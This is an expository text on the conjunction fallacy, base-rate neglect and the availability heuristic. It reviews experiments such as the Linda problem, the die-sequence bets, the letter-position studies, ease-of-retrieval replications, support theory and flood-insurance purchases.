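The conjunction fallacy is the judgment that "A and B" is more probable than B alone. This is wrong whatever the base rates and likelihood ratios are, so an experimenter can detect it without knowing any of them. Base-rate neglect is harder to establish from a particular answer, because people can usually defend the answer, as with Tom W., by claiming that the description is strong enough evidence.

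The best-known test of the conjunction fallacy, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, describes a woman called Linda who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants compared the statement that Linda is a bank teller with the statement that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so the added detail makes the second statement fit her better.

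The detail also makes the statement less likely to be true. Suppose there are 10,000 bank tellers, 1,000 of them are active feminists, and the description is true of 2% of the feminists and 0.1% of the others. It then fits 20 feminist tellers and 9 other tellers. The description fits feminist tellers better, in that it is about seven times as common among them (2%) as among tellers in general (0.29%). But 29 tellers match the description, and only 20 of them are feminists. Whatever numbers we choose, feminist tellers cannot outnumber tellers, because every feminist teller is a teller.

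### Linda in several formats

Tversky and Kahneman first checked that the detail increased resemblance. Of 88 undergraduates, 85% ranked Linda as most like a typical feminist, then a feminist bank teller, then a bank teller. Other participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, and between 85% and 90% of them put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, did no better than undergraduates with no training.

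This surprised Tversky and Kahneman, who had expected people to notice that one statement included the other. They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the relation obvious.

| Task | Participants | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
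| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

The $10 bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller is dominated by the bet that she is a bank teller, which pays in all the same cases and also if she is a teller but not a feminist. More than half of the participants still chose the dominated bet. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that betting helped the others avoid this mistake by making them think about when each bet would pay. The statistics students mostly applied the conjunction rule when they rated only the two statements about Linda, although training had made no difference when the statements were part of a longer list.

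Many participants noticed that one statement included the other but did not see why it mattered. In another group, 65% found the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more convincing than the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. One participant, after accepting the conjunction rule, explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule, so the description must cause the error.

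Physicians made the same error about patients. In one problem, a woman had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. When ranking her possible symptoms by probability, most physicians put the two symptoms together above partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, the error rate among 103 internists ranged from 73% to 100% and averaged 91%. In a later discussion with 24 other physicians who had made these errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

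A detail can also make an event seem more probable by explaining it. When asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with another man's age, which removed the causal link. In a problem about a runner, 48% of students ranked the combination of a fast second half and a mile under four minutes as more probable than either event alone. Averaging the two probabilities would not produce this ranking, because the average lies between them.

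### Betting on a die

The bet on Linda still depends on how people understand a statement about her. Tversky and Kahneman therefore designed a choice with no personality description and no mention of probability. A die has four green faces and two red ones. The experimenter rolls it 20 times and records the greens (G) and reds (R) in order. Participants choose one of three sequences and win $25 if it appears on successive rolls:

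- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

GRGRRR is RGRRR with a G in front, so whenever a bet on GRGRRR wins, a bet on RGRRR wins too. But the bet on RGRRR can also win alone, because RGRRR can appear after a red or at the start of the 20 rolls.

Each roll is green with probability 2/3 and red with probability 1/3. The probability that five particular rolls produce RGRRR is

(1/3)⁴ × (2/3) = 2/243 ≈ 0.0082

The sequence can start on any of the first 16 rolls, so it appears 16 × 2/243 ≈ 0.132 times on average. The probability that it appears at least once is slightly lower, about 0.125, because it occasionally appears more than once. For GRGRRR, the probability for six particular rolls is

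(1/3)⁴ × (2/3)² = 4/729 ≈ 0.0055

GRGRRR has 15 possible starting points, so it appears 0.082 times on average, and at least once with a probability of about 0.081. The expected value of the $25 bet is therefore about $3.12 on RGRRR and $2.02 on GRGRRR. Choosing GRGRRR gives up $1.10 in expected value, more than a third of the better bet's value. Risk aversion cannot justify this choice, because both bets have the same prize and RGRRR is more likely to win.

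GRGRRR looks more like the output of this die. Two thirds of the die's faces are green, and green makes up a third of GRGRRR but only a fifth of RGRRR. In a separate group of 50, 88% ranked GRGRRR the most representative of the three sequences. When 125 students played for real money, 65% bet on it. Among other students who made the choice hypothetically, 62% chose it, so real payoffs made no noticeable difference.

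Few participants seem to have noticed that one sequence contained the other. Tversky and Kahneman then showed 88 new students an argument from dominance and an argument from the proportions of red and green, and asked which was correct. Of these students, 76% endorsed the dominance argument. People who bet on GRGRRR were therefore probably not acting on a considered preference.

Macdonald suggested in 1986 that participants may have misunderstood the bet, thinking that only the numbers of reds and greens mattered and not their order. On this reading GRGRRR is the better choice, because four reds and two greens come up in six rolls with probability 0.082, while four reds and one green come up in five rolls with probability 0.041. Tversky and Kahneman also tried RGRRRG in place of GRGRRR, and 63% preferred it to RGRRR. That result does not rule out Macdonald's reading, because RGRRRG has the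 same numbers of reds and greens as GRGRRR. But the instructions specified that the chosen sequence had to appear on successive rolls, and most of the students who compared the arguments endorsed one that depends on order, so it is doubtful that most participants misread the bet this way.

### What participants may have understood

In conversation, when "a bank teller" is mentioned alongside "a bank teller who is a feminist", people may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. On that reading, the longer statement can be more probable, and betting on it can be sensible. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this objection and used separate ratings partly because it makes sense to rate two statements even when one includes the other, so people have less reason to read "not a feminist" into the shorter one. They also asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken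 a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

The objection has more force for Linda than for the physicians. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviews later studies and estimates that between 20% and 50% of participants take "bank teller" to exclude feminists. In a study by Dulany and Hilton, 32 of 61 participants gave the wrong answer, but only 16 of them (26% of all participants) had read "bank teller" as leaving open whether Linda was a feminist. Changing the wording gave conflicting results. Macdonald and Gilhooly reduced errors from 75% to 21% by adding that the bank teller "may or may not" be a feminist and asking about Linda's life in ten years. Agnoli and Krantz used a similar phrase and found no support for the objection.

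Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that people may also misunderstand "probable". They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners assume what a speaker tells them is relevant. Under the conjunction rule, a person can compare the two statements about Linda without reading her description. Participants who assume the description matters may therefore take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and the feminist bank teller makes a more plausible story.

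To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, of whom 15 made the usual error, and then asked them to paraphrase "probability" for someone who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. But the students paraphrased the word after answering, which weakens this evidence because they may have chosen meanings that fitted their answers. The most common paraphrase, "possibility", also doesn't excuse the error, because if it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is possible that she is a bank teller.

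A second experiment, by Hertwig and Gigerenzer, is more persuasive. They first asked some participants how typical Linda was of each category, which gave them a use for the description, and then asked about probability. Of these participants, 59% committed the fallacy, compared with 88% of those asked only about probability. When participants thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%. Many people can evidently apply the conjunction rule once they see that the experimenter is not asking about resemblance.

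Bets avoid the word "probable" but do not remove every ambiguity. In 1993, Bar-Hillel and Neter studied a related error using a letter from an English-speaking country with modern technology and roaming wildlife. When asked where it was written, 43% of participants ranked Holland as more probable than Europe, and 37% preferred to bet on Holland. Resemblance does not explain this, because neither place fits the letter. Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest that participants were trying to be as specific as the question seemed to require. Some choices of a dominated bet may therefore have a cause other than representativeness.

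### Frequencies instead of probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that people made the error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave a higher answer to the second question. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when participants also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Fiedler found a similar reduction in the Linda problem in 1988.

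These results became central to a dispute about the whole research programme. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that several of Kahneman and Tversky's "cognitive illusions" disappear when people judge frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that frequency questions help mainly because they make it easier to see that one group includes the other. If so, the improvement should depend on people seeing the questions about both groups.

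Kahneman and Tversky tested whether asking for frequencies prevents the fallacy by having students imagine 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description. Among students who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Among those who estimated only one of the two numbers, the median answer was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers, but "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. These students still judged by resemblance, even though they were asked for a frequency.

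Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objected that when separate groups answered the two questions, nobody contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky had already compared this argument to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both drugs. The comparison is fair to the extent that random assignment shows the two questions lead similar people to incompatible estimates, but this does not show that any one person would choose a dominated bet when offered both bets.

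Hertwig and Gigerenzer later tested whether frequency questions reduce the conjunction error because they show that one group includes the other. They removed the stated number of women from the question and described Linda instead of a group, but still asked for frequencies. Only 16% of participants made the error, compared with 13% in the full frequency version. When they described a group of 200 women and asked for the *probability* that one of them was a bank teller, 67% made the error. This supports their view that the word "probability" causes much of the error. That view does not explain why the separate groups in the 1996 experiment gave incompatible answers even though they judged frequencies.

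Gigerenzer also disagreed with Kahneman and Tversky about what counts as an error. He pointed out that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so for them the probability that Linda is a bank teller has no meaning. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a patient is surely less likely to die within a week than within a year, even if nobody can put a number on either. Gigerenzer replied that if the patient is close to death, a sensible listener might think the question is whether the patient will die this week or later in the year. His reply shows that context can change what a question means, but the conjunction rule still applies once the meaning is fixed. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a philosophical assessment of the debate, concludes that he objected to researchers assuming standards for judging single events without defending them, but did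 not deny that such standards exist.

Gigerenzer's other main complaint was that the heuristics are too vague. Researchers can attribute neglect of base rates to representativeness and excessive reliance on them to anchoring, and so explain either result after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky replied by pointing to their separate measurements of resemblance, as in the Tom W. study. But those measurements do not predict when people will stop relying on resemblance and apply a rule.

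### Frequencies and base rates

Frequencies can also help people use base rates. In the earlier example of Steve, there were 20 farmers for every librarian, and the description was four times as common among librarians. Suppose the description fits 4 of 10 librarians and 20 of 200 farmers. Of the 24 men who fit, 4 are librarians, so the odds are 5 to 1 that Steve is a farmer. Someone with these counts does not need to multiply by the base rate, because the number of farmers who fit already reflects how many farmers there are.

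Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that presenting information as counts of this kind roughly tripled the share of answers that followed Bayes' rule, to about 50%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported a share of about 75%. Conversational cues also matter. Kahneman and Tversky's 1996 review cites experiments in which participants used base rates more when they read them after the personality description, or when experimenters encouraged them to think like statisticians.

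Experience with frequencies does not always lead people to use base rates. Gluck and Bower had participants diagnose 250 patients, one at a time, and told them after each guess whether it was right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When participants later estimated how often patients with a given symptom had the rarer disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people usually give base rates too little weight but do not ignore them, a more moderate claim than their early experiments suggested and a better fit to the evidence on both sides.

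### A joint test and its replication

Hertwig also objected to the 1996 experiment because "and" can combine two groups in ordinary speech, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Participants who read "bank tellers and active feminists" this way would have counted every woman in either group. In a 1997 study, Hertwig asked students about 1,000 women like Linda. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

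Kahneman and Hertwig agreed to settle the question with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three experiments in which separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a phrase. The experiments also used James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, who sounds like an artist, not a Republican. Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. The experiments differed mainly in how many unrelated categories, or fillers, participants also judged. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online. The table gives the average estimates.

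| Phrase | 2001, one filler | 2001, no filler | 2001, five fillers | 2021, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linda:** bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| **James:** Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

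The 2001 results partly supported both sides. Without fillers, the clearer phrase removed the effect for both Linda and James, as Hertwig had predicted. With five fillers, which participants ranked before estimating, the effect appeared for both people and both phrases, as Kahneman had predicted. Kahneman thought that comparing a phrase with other categories encourages people to judge by resemblance, while judging it alone encourages them to analyse it.

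The replication partly contradicted both explanations. It had no fillers, yet the Linda problem still produced a clear effect, and the two phrases gave almost the same estimates. This is strong evidence that a loose reading of "and" does not explain the Linda result. The James problem produced no effect with either phrase. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James matched his category less well than Linda matched hers. Participants estimated that 58 of 100 people like Linda would be feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James would be artists. If so, representativeness should predict a weaker effect for James, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

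Some of the other answers were unreliable. The group that judged bank tellers estimated on average that 21% of women and 10% of men in the general population were bank tellers, but only 9% of people overall, even though the overall figure must lie between the other two. Random noise in such estimates may contribute to some apparent conjunction errors.

### Money and discussion

Most people in these studies answered alone, and many had nothing to gain from a correct answer. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, tested whether people would still make the error under more realistic conditions. They gave the two-statement version of the Linda problem to 361 students in California. Some received a flat $2, while others received $4 only if they chose the correct answer. Students worked alone, or discussed the problem in pairs or threes before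 choosing individually.

| | Errors with flat payment | Errors with $4 for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Even the students who worked alone for a flat fee had a lower error rate than the 85% found in 1983. Discussion helped, but not as much as it could have. If one person who saw the answer always convinced the others, a group would fail only when all its members would have failed alone. For paid groups of three, that would mean an error rate of 0.33³, or about 4%. The actual rate was 10%, so some students who saw the answer apparently failed to persuade their partners.

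Besides being offered a reward, students in the $4 treatment learned that there was a correct answer, which could have prompted them to look for a logical relation between the statements. Hertwig and Gigerenzer describe a study by Donovan and Epstein in which telling participants to treat the problems as statistical lowered the error rate by about 30 percentage points from its usual level. The information may therefore explain part of the effect that Charness and colleagues attribute to money, and people making real decisions seldom receive such a hint.

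Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is "of no serious concern for economics". This is reasonable when people see both options side by side, can easily tell that one includes the other, and have time to discuss them. It is harder to reconcile with the die experiment, where 65% chose the dominated bet with $25 at stake. The incentive was weaker than the $25 suggests, because the better bet was worth only $1.10 more on average, whereas a correct answer about Linda earned $4. But the main difference is probably that it was harder to see that one sequence contained the other. A larger reward might not have helped, because participants had no reason to search for an error they had not noticed.

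In many economic decisions, people also see only one of the options. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47% on average. Suppose that a company would lose $1 million if relations were suspended. On these estimates, insurance against any suspension would be worth $1,400, while a policy that paid only if Russia also invaded Poland would be worth $4,700. A company offered only the narrower policy could overpay for it even after long discussion, unless someone asked what the broader one should cost.

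## Availability: judging frequency by what comes to mind

Those forecasters may have had another reason to rate a diplomatic break combined with an invasion of Poland as more likely than a break alone. The invasion supplies a cause, and people may find a break easier to imagine when they have a cause in mind.

People who judge by availability estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, describe this as the reverse of an old law of memory, which holds that repeated experience strengthens an association. People infer from a strong association that they have encountered the thing often.

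Judging frequency by what comes to mind usually works, but fame, vividness or recency can make a rare event easy to recall. Ease of recall also depends on how people search their memories. They can find words by first letter more easily than by third, and the ending "ing" brings many seven-letter words to mind.

People can judge how easily examples come to mind without completing the search for them. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 28 participants had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. For other categories, they actually listed the members. Across 16 categories, the average estimate correlated 0.93 with the average number listed.

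Availability can also let people's utilities influence their probability judgments, which expected utility theory keeps separate. People dwell on outcomes they strongly desire or fear, such as winning a sweepstake or dying in a plane crash, which makes those outcomes easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that extreme outcomes may therefore seem more likely than they are. A traveller who overestimates the chance of a crash because it would be terrible counts its severity in both the utility and the probability.

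### Names, committees and paths

To test the effect of fame, Tversky and Kahneman played participants a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 people who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people tried to recall the names and remembered, on average, 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

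A listener who remembers 12 women and 8 men has some evidence that there were more women, but it is a mistake to treat the remembered names as a fair sample. Listeners recalled about 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others, and dividing by these rates (12.3/0.65 and 8.4/0.42) gives the actual counts of 19 and 20. Few people could do that calculation, but anyone who realized that famous names are easier to remember could have been less sure of the answer.

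In other experiments people had to imagine the examples. How many different committees of two can a group of ten people form, and how many committees of eight? The answers are the same, because choosing eight members amounts to choosing two people to leave out:

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that the median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Committees of two are easier to think of because ten people divide into five separate pairs, whereas any two committees of eight share at least six members and are hard to tell apart. Participants gave similar answers when the question was about choosing a bus's stops from ten stations.

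Participants gave opposite answers to another pair of problems that had the same mathematics. In the first, they saw six rows of symbols, each with five Xs and one O, and considered paths that pass through one symbol in every row. Paths with six Xs make up (5/6)⁶, or 33%, of the total, while paths with five Xs and one O make up 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵, or 40%. Yet 54 of 73 participants thought the all-X paths were more numerous, presumably because Xs are easy to find in every row. In the second problem, six players each receive a card from a deck in which five sixths of the cards are marked X and the rest O. Of 82 participants, 71 correctly judged that five Xs and one O would be more common than six Xs.

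Tversky and Kahneman had predicted this reversal. The picture of paths draws attention to individual examples, so people judge by availability, while the description of the deck states a proportion that five Xs and one O resembles. Their prediction partly answers Gigerenzer's complaint that researchers choose a heuristic after seeing the result. Someone who bets on all Xs in the path problem but on five Xs and one O in the card problem treats the same chances differently. Even with a $1 bonus for the right answer, 38 of 50 students still chose wrongly in the path problem.

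The same heuristic can make two things seem to occur together more often than they do. Loren and Jean Chapman showed untrained judges the drawings and symptoms of invented patients. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, and they saw such connections even when the true correlation was negative. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by how strongly people associate the two, and supported their explanation with pairs of personality traits. Participants recalled the second trait in 41% of related pairs, such as "selfish" and "greedy", but in only 19% of unrelated pairs. They also judged that the related pairs had appeared more often, though the difference was small. A clinician who makes this mistake could base a treatment on a symptom that has no diagnostic value.

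### The dispute over letters

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words, leaving out words of fewer than three letters. All five are more common in third position, but a majority chose the first position for each letter, and 105 people did so for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter appeared first twice as often as third. In a related version, paying participants for accuracy had no effect.

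This became a textbook example of availability, although the experiment had not measured how easily people could think of the words. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, also objected to the choice of letters. Of the 20 English consonants they counted, 12 are more common in first position than in third. Someone who knew this, but nothing specific about K, could reasonably guess that K is too.

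Sedlmeier and colleagues compared several explanations using German words, asking people about 13 letters in first and second position. They measured availability by giving people ten seconds to write down words with a letter in each position, and by timing how long others took to think of one word. By both measures, words with the letter in first position were generally at least as easy to produce as words with it in second. Availability therefore predicts that people will rarely, if ever, estimate that a letter is less common in first position than in second.

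Their own hypothesis was that people keep track of letter frequencies but give estimates too close to the middle:

estimate = 50% + 0.3 × (actual share − 50%)

When R is one of the first two letters of a German word, it comes first about 20% of the time, so the predicted estimate is 41%. When 390 students each judged one letter, the median estimates for C, L, N and R, which are all more common in second position, were below 50%. The estimates followed the true order of the letters much more closely than the order predicted by availability. The same was true in another experiment, in which participants practised producing words before they estimated.

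These results are strong evidence against a general bias toward the first position, but they do not explain the 1973 finding. Moving toward 50% cannot take an estimate past 50%, and the original participants put the share of first positions at about 67%. That figure would be easier to explain if participants knew that most consonants appear more often in the first position, but Sedlmeier and colleagues found little support for this explanation in German.

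The evidence in English is mixed. Peter White added five consonants that are more common in first position, and participants judged all five correctly, as well as N, R and V, but not K and L. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful repetition of the original experiment in the 2016 project Many Labs 3. Its roughly 2,900 participants favoured the first position by half a standard deviation on average. The original result is therefore reproducible, but repeating it does not resolve the objection to the choice of letters. The experiment with famous names is better evidence for availability because the investigators also measured recall.

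### Ease of recall and the number of items recalled

The experiment with famous names doesn't show whether listeners judged by how easily those names came to mind, as the theory holds, or by how many of them they remembered. The psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982 that the second possibility would make the heuristic rather trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, designed a task in which ease of recall and number of examples should have opposite effects. They asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Pretests had shown that most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but struggled to produce more than ten. If people judge by the number of examples, describing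 twelve assertive acts should make them feel more assertive than describing six, but if they judge by ease, the struggle to find twelve should make them feel less assertive.

The students seemed to judge their assertiveness by how easily examples came to mind. A second experiment, with 158 students, repeated the pattern, and the last examples in each list showed no sign that students asked for twelve had resorted to weaker ones. In a third experiment, 78 students listened to music while recalling examples. Schwarz and colleagues told some that the music would help them remember times they had been assertive, and others that it would help them remember times they had been unassertive. Some students could therefore attribute the ease or difficulty they felt to the music, and for them the pattern reversed. In the table, higher numbers mean that people rated themselves as more assertive.

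| Experiment | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (ratings from 1 to 10) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Third, music could not explain the ease or difficulty (1 to 9) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Third, music could explain it (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

Alexander Rothman and Schwarz applied the method to a judgment of risk. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes how they asked people to recall either three or eight of their own habits that could raise their risk of heart disease. Those with no family history of the disease felt less vulnerable after recalling eight habits than after recalling three. Such a person might decide against a medical test because they found it hard to recall many reasons to have it.

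The first and third experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the key result in the first narrowly missed statistical significance. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 later studies and found a medium-sized effect, though publication bias might account for up to a third of it. The ease participants reported explained only a third to a half of the effect. Part of the rest may come from people thinking of more counterexamples when they have to produce a long list.

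Researchers disagree about how much publication bias there was. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that selective publication could account for all 200 significant results. *Ease of retrieval experiences and judgment* (2021) tested the published literature with a different statistical method, detected no publication bias, and concluded that the effect was reliable.

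New experiments planned in advance avoid that dispute, and their results count against the effect. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki and colleagues, 2021) repeated the assertiveness study with 661 people and found no effect on ratings of assertiveness. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on how people come to like things they have seen paired with something pleasant. Asking for more or fewer memories changed how easy recall felt but did not affect liking. People who found recall easier showed stronger effects of the pairings, but a third factor, such as better memory, could explain that correlation.

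These failures make the evidence for ease of recall as a separate cue much weaker than it seemed in 2017. They don't prove that ease never matters, since asking people to list many examples may be a poor way to change it. They also don't affect the evidence that people rely on a biased set of remembered examples. This version of availability is less trivial than Taylor suggested, because although everyone judges by what comes to mind, a careful person would also consider why it came to mind, and most people who heard the famous names evidently didn't.

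### Support theory

What comes to mind also depends on how someone describes an event. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler built this into a general account of probability judgment called support theory. It assigns probabilities to descriptions, which Tversky and Koehler called hypotheses, whereas standard probability theory assigns them to events. Each description A has some support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability that A is true rather than its rival B is

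P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose a passenger's support for "the train will be late" is 20 and for "the train will be on time" is 80. The judged probability of a late train is 20/100, or 0.20. Now suppose the first description is changed to "the train will be late because of a signal fault, a staff shortage or some other reason". This describes the same event, but it brings to mind causes that the short version did not. If the three parts have support of 15, 10 and 10, the total is 35, and the judged probability rises to 35/115, or about 0.30.

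Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of its parts. According to the theory, a description has at least as much support after unpacking, because mentioning a possibility can remind people of it and makes it seem more important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. One group put the probability of a natural cause at 58% on average. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, at 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

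The theory predicts incoherence only between different descriptions of the same event. The passenger's probabilities for "late" and "on time" add up to 1 whichever description of lateness is used, so checking either pair alone would not reveal the problem. But this passenger would sell a £1 bet on a late train for £0.20 and then pay £0.30 for the same bet when lateness is described in the longer form. The two bets cancel out, leaving a sure loss of £0.10.

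However, Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking can lower a judged probability if the listed examples are untypical. A person who reads "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" may think mainly about the listed diseases and give too little weight to more common causes of death. The finding contradicts the simplest form of support theory, but it fits the idea that people judge by what the wording brings to mind.

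### Paying more for less insurance

Researchers can use insurance to test whether descriptions affect choices, because a policy must say what it covers. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for a hypothetical $100,000 life insurance policy on a flight. People offered an average of $14.12 for a policy covering death from terrorism and $12.03 for one covering death from any reason.

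Death from any cause includes death from terrorism, so the offers violate the conjunction rule and are higher for a dominated policy than for the one that dominates it. If people offered the expected payout, $14.12 would imply a 1 in 7,100 chance of dying from terrorism, and $12.03 would imply a 1 in 8,300 chance of dying from any cause.

The difference of about $2 is small, but a third policy makes the pattern clearer. People offered $10.31 on average for insurance against death from mechanical failure unrelated to terrorism. This policy and the terrorism policy never pay for the same death, and full coverage includes both, so people should offer no more for the two together than for full coverage. The two offers add up to $24.43, about twice the offer for full coverage. Support theory predicts this result when "any reason" brings few particular dangers to mind.

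Separate groups answered, as with the forecasts about Poland, so no one person was inconsistent. People may also have offered more because terrorism frightened them, without thinking it more probable. Offering more out of fear would still violate expected utility theory, as long as the money is worth as much to the family whatever the cause of death, but the error would lie in the decision weight rather than in the subjective probability.

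### Flood insurance after a flood

People who live on flood plains have money at stake and recent floods to remember. In a 1962 study quoted by Tversky and Kahneman, the geographer Robert Kates described them as "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed unable to imagine a flood worse than the recent ones. If availability guides their decisions, they should buy insurance after a flood and let it lapse as the memory fades.

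Justin Gallagher reported this pattern in American data in 2014. The number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9% in the year after a community flooded, then returned to its previous level over roughly nine years. Carolyn Kousky reported in 2017 that the number of policies rose by about 7% in the year after a hurricane and that the increase was gone within three years.

Buying insurance after a flood can be rational, because a flood is evidence about the risk. The later decline in purchases is harder to justify. Suppose a homeowner knows of one flood in the past 100 years and estimates the yearly risk at 1%. If there is a flood the following year, the record is two floods in 101 years, or 1.98%. After nine more years without a flood, it is two in 110, or 1.82%. A homeowner who used the whole record would keep more than four fifths of the increase in estimated risk, so purchases should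 have stayed well above their old level.

A person could reasonably give less weight to old floods if the risk were changing. But to return to the original estimate within nine years, they would have to believe that a flood a decade ago is almost irrelevant to the risk today, which is implausible for most rivers. Gallagher concluded that the purchases best fitted a model in which people update by Bayes' rule but forget past floods or never knew about them. Not knowing about a flood is compatible with rational learning. A family that has just moved to the area may not have heard of the last flood, and purchases could fall as such families replace older residents, even if no one forgets. The data are therefore evidence against learning from the complete record, but they do not show that fading memories caused the decline.

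The effect of news reports is similarly hard to interpret. Gallagher found that unflooded communities in the same television market as a flooded one increased their purchases by about a third as much as flooded communities did. Coverage could have made floods easier to imagine, or it could have told people something useful about the regional risk. Evidence on other dangers once seemed to favour the first explanation. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. Many writers blamed the attention that newspapers give to murder. However, Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, analysed the original data together with later replications and found that although the press did over-report dramatic deaths, people's estimates showed no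 reliable bias in the same direction.

People may also buy or drop flood insurance for reasons unrelated to how likely they think a flood is. Homeowners may have to buy it to receive federal disaster aid, and Kousky attributed part of the increase after hurricanes to this rule. Others may drop their policies because they feel they have wasted the premiums. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, found that people tended to see insurance as an investment that should pay something back. In laboratory experiments, participants preferred to insure against likely small losses and often refused insurance against rare large ones, the opposite of what expected utility theory predicts for people who dislike risk. A homeowner with this attitude could cancel after several years without a flood, even if their estimate of the risk hadn't changed.

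The same project included interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas, about half of them insured. Many had little idea how likely a flood was or how much damage it could do. Even those with definite figures in mind often made choices that did not fit expected utility theory, so correcting their beliefs would not have been enough. Many uninsured owners expected no federal aid after a disaster, so they were not simply relying on the government.

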